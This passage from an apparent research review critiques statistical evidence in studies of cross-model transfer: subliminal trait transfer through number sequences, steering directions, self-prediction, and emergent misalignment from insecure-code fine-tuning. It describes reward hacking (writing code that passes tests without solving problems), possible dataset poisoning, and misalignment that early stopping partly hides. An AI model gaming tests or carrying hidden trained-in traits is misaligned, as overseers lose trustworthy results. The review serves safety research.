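Adding a little of the translated activations made no detectable difference (the 95% interval for the gain was −0.4 to +1.3 points). Replacing the larger model's activations with the translated ones destroyed its performance, even after the researchers corrected the translated activations' length. Reinserting the model's own activations had no effect, so the insertion method did not cause the loss.

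Even a similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, which leaves an error about 23% as long as the activation. The details that distinguish one question from another could easily be lost in that error. Translated activations from the wrong question gave 0.6%, about as bad as those from the right one, which supports this explanation.

The failure to improve on 8.8% is less informative, because the larger model had already read the whole question and the smaller model may have had nothing useful to add. The smaller model's text messages did not help either. A fairer test would give the smaller model a fact that the larger one needs and can't see. The experiment is better evidence that similarity scores don't establish that a receiving model can use the map's output.

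In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) looked for directions behind six reasoning habits in a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They mapped each direction into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested whether it correlated with how often that model showed the same habit on programming problems.

| Habit | Correlation with the habit in the receiving model |
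|---|---|
| Changing strategy | 0.031 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −0.002 |
| Correcting itself | 0.004 |
| Checking a result | −0.019 |
| Restating the problem | −0.053 |
| Breaking the problem into parts | 0.160 |

The first four correlations are indistinguishable from zero. The fifth is statistically significant but tiny and has the wrong sign. Only the direction for breaking a problem into parts has a clear positive correlation with its habit. That direction also has a correlation of 0.132 with the difficulty of the problem, so it could be tracking difficulty, since harder problems may have more parts. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, the correlation with the habit should be no higher than 0.132, and it is higher. Difficulty as measured therefore can't fully explain the result, but the researchers estimated difficulty from how often models solved each problem, and a better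 estimate might explain the rest.

They then steered the receiving model with four of the directions at nine strengths. Stronger steering did not consistently change how often the habits occurred, how long the model reasoned or how often it was right. This is evidence against control across models, but it would be more convincing if the same directions had first worked in the model they came from, because a direction that can't control its own model is unlikely to control another. In the original model, the researchers did test a direction from which they could read a problem's difficulty, and steering along it had no more effect than steering along random or orthogonal directions.

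Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a similar gap within a single model. He identified a component of Qwen2.5-7B that the model needed for calculations with clock times, and copied its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21 nats. It rose by 1.34 nats when he copied the activation from another subtraction question instead, so the first increase is not evidence of transfer.

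## What a few pairs of models allow one to conclude

An experiment with a matched control and a specificity control can show that a behaviour passed between the models it tested. Researchers usually want to conclude more. Some use the result to explain how the behaviour passed, and others generalise to language models as a whole. A few pairs of models are often too little evidence for either.

### Using a second base model to identify the mechanism

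When data from one model passes a trait to a model of different origin, many researchers conclude that the data's meaning must carry the trait, since meaning is what unrelated models share. When the trait passes only between copies of the same model, they conclude that signals specific to that model carry it.

A 2025 experiment on reward hacking relied on this reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. The researchers prompted a model to cheat on programming problems, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained on the remaining honest solutions without the prompt. This produced more cheating than standard training. To test whether hidden signals were responsible, they trained other base models on the same data, expecting no increase if the effect was largely subliminal. Every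 base model they tried cheated more than it did after standard training, so they concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal.

That conclusion is probably right, but the data contain more direct evidence for it. The solutions came with written reasoning, and about half of it mentioned the test cases. Any model could learn from this to focus on passing tests. Models with different names can also share an origin. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for example, probably come from the same checkpoint.

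An effect in a second base model also doesn't show how much of the original effect was due to meaning. Subtracting the effect in the unrelated model from the effect in the teacher's own model would isolate the model-specific part only if all models responded equally to the part they share. When Tang and colleagues trained students on teachers' probabilities, the student gained more from a different model than from a teacher built on its own base model in 13 of 30 pairs, so subtraction would give a negative model-specific part in those 13. Stronger teachers can't explain all of these cases, because in five of them the different model had the weaker preference.

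### Whether transfer between families counts as subliminal learning

The November 2025 experiment in which Gemma's text passed on a liking for Stalin or New York City started an argument about what to call the effect. One reader wanted to call it "subtle generalization" and reserve "subliminal learning" for effects that do not pass between different models. The reader drew this distinction because a monitor built on one model might never detect a signal that only another model can use, but could plausibly learn to spot a faint theme in ordinary text.

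One of the researchers doubted that subliminal learning and subtle generalization have different mechanisms. Each token in the training data shifts the model's weights slightly. In ordinary data these shifts mostly cancel, but in biased data many of them point in a similar direction and add up. On this view, the two differ only in whether the shifts favour the target in many models or just one. Another reader thought this difference was enough to make them separate mechanisms. Any model could learn an association that exists in the world, such as tweed being more popular in the United Kingdom, but some associations exist only inside one model, as a result of its initial weights and training.

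The first reader also guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could often name the target after reading the data. Someone tested this by giving it 1,000 examples from each dataset and the researchers' write-up with the targets blanked out. Claude identified New York City, the United Kingdom and Stalin, but missed Catholicism and Reagan. In an earlier, harder test, the researchers told Claude only that someone might have poisoned a dataset meant to make a model concise. Of the three targets it identified in the easier test, it found only Stalin in the harder one. So another model could detect meaning in the text, but knowing what to look for helped a great deal.

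It is more useful to define subliminal learning by how the data looks, as Cloud and colleagues did, and then test which models it affects. If it were instead defined as learning that stays within one model, no experiment could show it passing between model families, and the claim that it needs a shared origin would be true by definition.

### What number frequencies can carry

Both sides of that argument assume that a signal is either meaningful to every model or private to one. Tang and colleagues found a signal that fits neither description. They took the first number from each of 10,000 sequences written by an animal-loving teacher and counted how often each number occurred. Then they took sequences written by the original model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. The new numbers had no connection to the prompt or to each other. The share of transfer that survived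 is

*retention = (student of resampled numbers − control) / (student of real numbers − control)*

For dogs in Pythia-160M, the student trained on the real numbers gave "dog" an average probability of 73.0%, compared with 45.9% for the student trained on the resampled numbers and 1.1% for the control. Retention, the share of the increase over the control that remained after resampling, was therefore 62%. Across four animals and three versions of the model, retention ranged from 40% to 92%.

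Any model can learn how often each number occurs, and the counts would fit on a few sheets of paper. They don't refer to dogs, yet the student's preference for dogs rose. So a signal can be one that any model could learn, even if the link from the signal to the trait exists only inside the student. It also mattered which particular numbers were frequent. When the researchers swapped the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell to about the level of the control in five of six comparisons.

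This weakens the inference in both directions. A preference may fail to transfer to a second model even though the signal is simple and public, because only the first model links those numbers to dogs. It may also transfer because both models picked up the same accidental link from similar pretraining text, which is not meaning in the ordinary sense. Tang and colleagues ran the experiment only with a teacher and student from the same pretraining run, so it can't show how often either happens. Giving the resampled numbers to students built from other models is an obvious next step.

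The range of 40% to 92% also needs care because these teachers wrote only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per sequence on average, while the resampled sequences contained about ten. The students therefore saw far more draws from the teacher's distribution. With one resampled number per sequence, retention for dogs in Pythia-160M was 29% instead of 62%. For twelve teachers that wrote longer sequences, retention averaged only 11%, even with about ten resampled numbers per sequence.

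The result also varies between models. In four OLMo models that learned to prefer elephants, retention was between 5% and 36%. When earlier researchers shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its replies, transfer mostly disappeared in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Their lower transfer can't be explained by a harsher test, because shuffling preserves the teacher's full set of numbers and so removes less information than resampling. The signal may depend more on the order of the numbers in some models than in others. If so, a mechanism identified in one model family may not apply to another.

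Correlations between a proposed mechanism and the amount of transfer can also mislead. Blank and colleagues supported their steering-vector account partly by showing that preferences transferred well for animals with effective vectors. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.80 across 102 teachers that all preferred dogs. But teachers with stronger preferences had both more effective vectors and more transfer to their students. After adjustment for preference strength, the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. This does not affect Blank and colleagues' stronger evidence, which came from removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers. Changing a suspected cause directly is a much better way to identify a mechanism than observing which models are affected.

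### Predicting one's own behaviour

Research on introspection uses the same reasoning. If a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, it may have information about itself that is unavailable from outside. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested this as part of a study of how well models answer questions about their own behaviour. In one example, adding a misleading fact to a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. When the researchers asked whether the change would affect its answer, GPT-5.5 said no.

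Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to predict their own behaviour. All three improved, including on problems from datasets not used in training. To test whether the models had learned to introspect, the researchers had trained models predict each other, estimating how likely a change to the prompt was to change the answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, which suggests that general ability and knowledge of how language models behave were at least as useful as being the model in question. With Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B, however, there was an advantage to being the model whose behaviour was predicted. The researchers conclude that the improvement is not consistent evidence of introspection.

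That is a fair reading, but the comparison could also hide a real own-model advantage, because Qwen is the stronger predictor. Suppose Llama scores 0.25 when predicting itself and 0.20 when predicting Qwen, while Qwen scores 0.30 when predicting Llama and 0.40 when predicting itself. Qwen beats Llama at predicting Llama, yet the two models average 0.325 on themselves and 0.25 on each other. Each therefore does better on itself than its general ability and the difficulty of the target would suggest. Calculating this difference, which is the diagonal effect from the confusion-matrix method, would be a better test, but it would still cover very few models. The results were averaged over 20 seeds, but different seeds only select different test questions, and more questions cannot make up for having only two or three models.

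### How many models become misaligned

A researcher needs a sample of models to say how often an effect occurs. Schreiber and Goldstein's study of emergent misalignment has one of the larger samples, with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters from four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS). They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

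The table shows the score after secure code minus the score after insecure code, so a positive number means insecure code did more damage. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
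| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | data missing |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent only when it is significant with both seeds, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B meet this criterion. Requiring both seeds guards well against false positives, which are a concern because about one of the 23 tests should be significant by chance. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's significant result in the opposite direction may be an example. But the criterion also makes it easy to miss real effects. If a model's effect reaches significance in half of all training runs, it will be significant with both seeds only a quarter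 of the time.

The rule also does not distinguish a small effect from a noisy measurement. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has a larger average difference than Qwen3-235B, 1.82 against 1.12, but does not count as consistent because its first result, a difference of 1.34, was too uncertain (p = 0.205). The researchers excluded completions that were code, which may have left very few for this model. A difference of 1.34 on this scale can have a p-value that high only if at least one of the two versions had fewer than about 50 scored completions out of 720.

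Even if we accept the count of two in 12, the true share of models that become consistently misaligned could be anywhere from 2% to 48%, and that range assumes the models were a random sample, which they are not. The choice of training data also matters at least as much as the choice of models. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned. This is partly unsurprising because many of the test sentences are about safety and harm, which reckless medical advice involves directly. Still, the count of two in 12 applies to one dataset of insecure code and does not measure how vulnerable models are to bad data in general.

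### Does size cause the problem?

When GPT-4o was included, using an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and the secure-insecure difference was 0.67. With medical advice, it was 0.90. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size is the main predictor of vulnerability, but they acknowledge that the largest models could account for the correlation and that model family could be confounded with size.

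The second concern is serious because the only two models above 235 billion parameters are both DeepSeek-V3.1, one before and one after its training as an assistant. If something about DeepSeek's pretraining made the model vulnerable, both would be affected, and that single cause would count as two data points in the correlation with size. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B also appear in both base and chat versions, so the 13 models come from at most ten pretraining runs.

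The nine models below 200 billion parameters show little sign of a trend. Their published differences have a correlation of about 0.3 with model size, which could easily be chance with so few models. The four largest models do seem to differ from the rest, but four are too few to tell whether the reason is size or another property they share. A better test would compare models of several sizes from one developer, all trained on the same data.

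### Stopping the training earlier

Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved each model repeatedly during training and looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly less aligned than the secure one. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by that checkpoint. It had learned at least 90% in five of the runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

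A checkpoint counted as safe if the difference had a p-value of at least 0.05. But a test can miss a real difference, and choosing the latest checkpoint that passes makes this more likely. Suppose a model is misaligned at five checkpoints and the test detects this 80% of the time at each. If the misses are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will pass. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new completions would address this problem. It is less of a concern for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the first seed, because the difference stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply.

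The early-stopped versions of the two consistently misaligned models were also tested with a system prompt telling them to be evil. DeepSeek-V3.1 then gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the 36% of the version trained on secure code than to the 74% of the fully trained one. Early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time under several hostile prompts, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and far above the secure-code version's 21% to 27%. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek but mainly hidden it in Qwen. Testing only DeepSeek would therefore have supported a confident conclusion opposite to the one from testing only Qwen.

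With medical advice, the researchers found no safe checkpoint at which a model had learned 90% of the task. OpenAI does not let customers save GPT-4o during training, so the researchers reduced GPT-4o's learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the difference and preserved 97.7% of the task performance, but the remaining difference was highly significant. These results are a good reason to check a model's behaviour during training, but they do not show that emergent misalignment is generally avoidable.

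### Why ten pairs are not ten tests

Zhao and Zhong compared the patterns of gains among related traits in five models. Five models form ten pairs, and the median correlation between the patterns was 0.72 for cities, 0.46 for animals and 0.59 for colours. The ten results behind each median are not independent, because each model appears in four of the pairs, so a single unusual model would affect 40% of them. Two of the five models are also Qwen models.

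A simple model of transfer shows how much this matters. Suppose the effect for each pair depends on both models:

*effect(i, j) = average + uᵢ + uⱼ + noise*

Here *uᵢ* is how much model *i* tends to raise the effect, and these values have variance σ². If a study tests every pair among *n* models, the differences between models contribute *4σ²/n* to the variance of the average effect. Five models give ten pairs and a contribution of 0.8σ². Ten pairs with no model in common would require 20 models, and the contribution would be only 0.2σ². If differences between models cause most of the variation, the ten pairs from five models therefore give about as much information as two and a half independent pairs, and the margin of error is twice what one would calculate by assuming that all ten are independent.

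When Tang and colleagues compare two conditions, they randomly reassign whole pairs of models instead of individual students. In OLMo, they compared three pairs in which teacher and student were the same model with three pairs whose models had different initial weights but shared pretraining text. Each group contained 1,050 students, and the first gained 8.3 points more. But there are only 20 ways to divide six pairs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is the value they obtained. Training more students on the same pairs could not have made the result significant.

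The null results also cluster around particular models. In OLMo, 12 of 15 pairs of different models showed significant transfer, and in all three exceptions the teacher had trained on the Dolma text collection. The bear experiment formed 30 pairs from only nine models, and the student was Pythia-160M in all four exceptions. It is more accurate to say that one model was a poor teacher of elephants and another was a poor student of larger models than to report that transfer fails in 20% or 13% of pairs.

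### Testing both directions

Swapping teacher and student is a separate test, because a model can be good at one role and poor at the other. In the OLMo experiments, the model pretrained on the C4 text collection passed its preference to copies of itself less strongly than the other two models did, but it taught different models at least as well as either of those two. A researcher who first tested each teacher on its own copy and dropped the weakest would have excluded one of the best teachers for the cross-model test.

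Testing transfer in both directions between two models does not give two independent pieces of evidence about models in general. It is best to test and report both directions but count them as one pair when estimating how widely a finding holds. Averaging them can hide a strong effect in one direction. How well a model teaches or learns also depends on the trait, so a model that is good at teaching a liking for dogs may be less effective with cats.

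### Choosing traits and settings after the results

Testing more models helps less if researchers report only the combinations that worked. With independent tests of 30 traits and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false success is 79%. If chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 30 settings will appear to show a gain of about 4 points even if nothing transferred. Tang and colleagues account for this by comparing students with the best control under any setting and by repeating the search in their reshuffled data.

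Whether a study finds transfer can depend on the trait it tests. Between Pythia models that shared only the order of their pretraining data, 28% of students of dog-loving teachers beat every control, far more than expected by chance. For lions, the figure was 5%, which was not significant. A team that had tested only lions would have reported that preferences do not transfer between these models. Tang and colleagues chose animals that the models already favoured. This is a reasonable way to get a measurable effect, and they chose the animals before training any students, but their results may therefore not apply to rarer preferences.

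Researchers can also choose which outcome to emphasize after seeing the results. Zhao and Zhong found that some other trait usually gained more than the teacher's own, so a researcher who looks at all 30 traits can almost always find one that rose and explain why it is related. They avoided this problem by fixing the groups of similar traits in advance and comparing them with random groups of the same size. All 30 of their experimental conditions passed that test, but the teacher and student shared a base model in every one.

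Researchers also choose when to stop training, and that choice can make shared origin look more or less important. Transfer between copies of the same Pythia model usually peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the data and then declined, in one case to 11% of its peak. Average transfer between different Pythia models was still rising after 20 passes.

Selecting test questions has the same effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original emergent misalignment experiment on GPT-4o, the secure and insecure versions differed by 11.7 points on the original team's eight hand-picked questions and by 6.5 points on the 48 questions fixed in advance. The difference was real in both cases, but the hand-picked questions made it look almost twice as large.

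Searching for an effect is acceptable, since there may be no other way to find a rare one. A team can try many traits, settings and stopping points on some models, then fix these choices and run the experiment once on models from families not used in the search.
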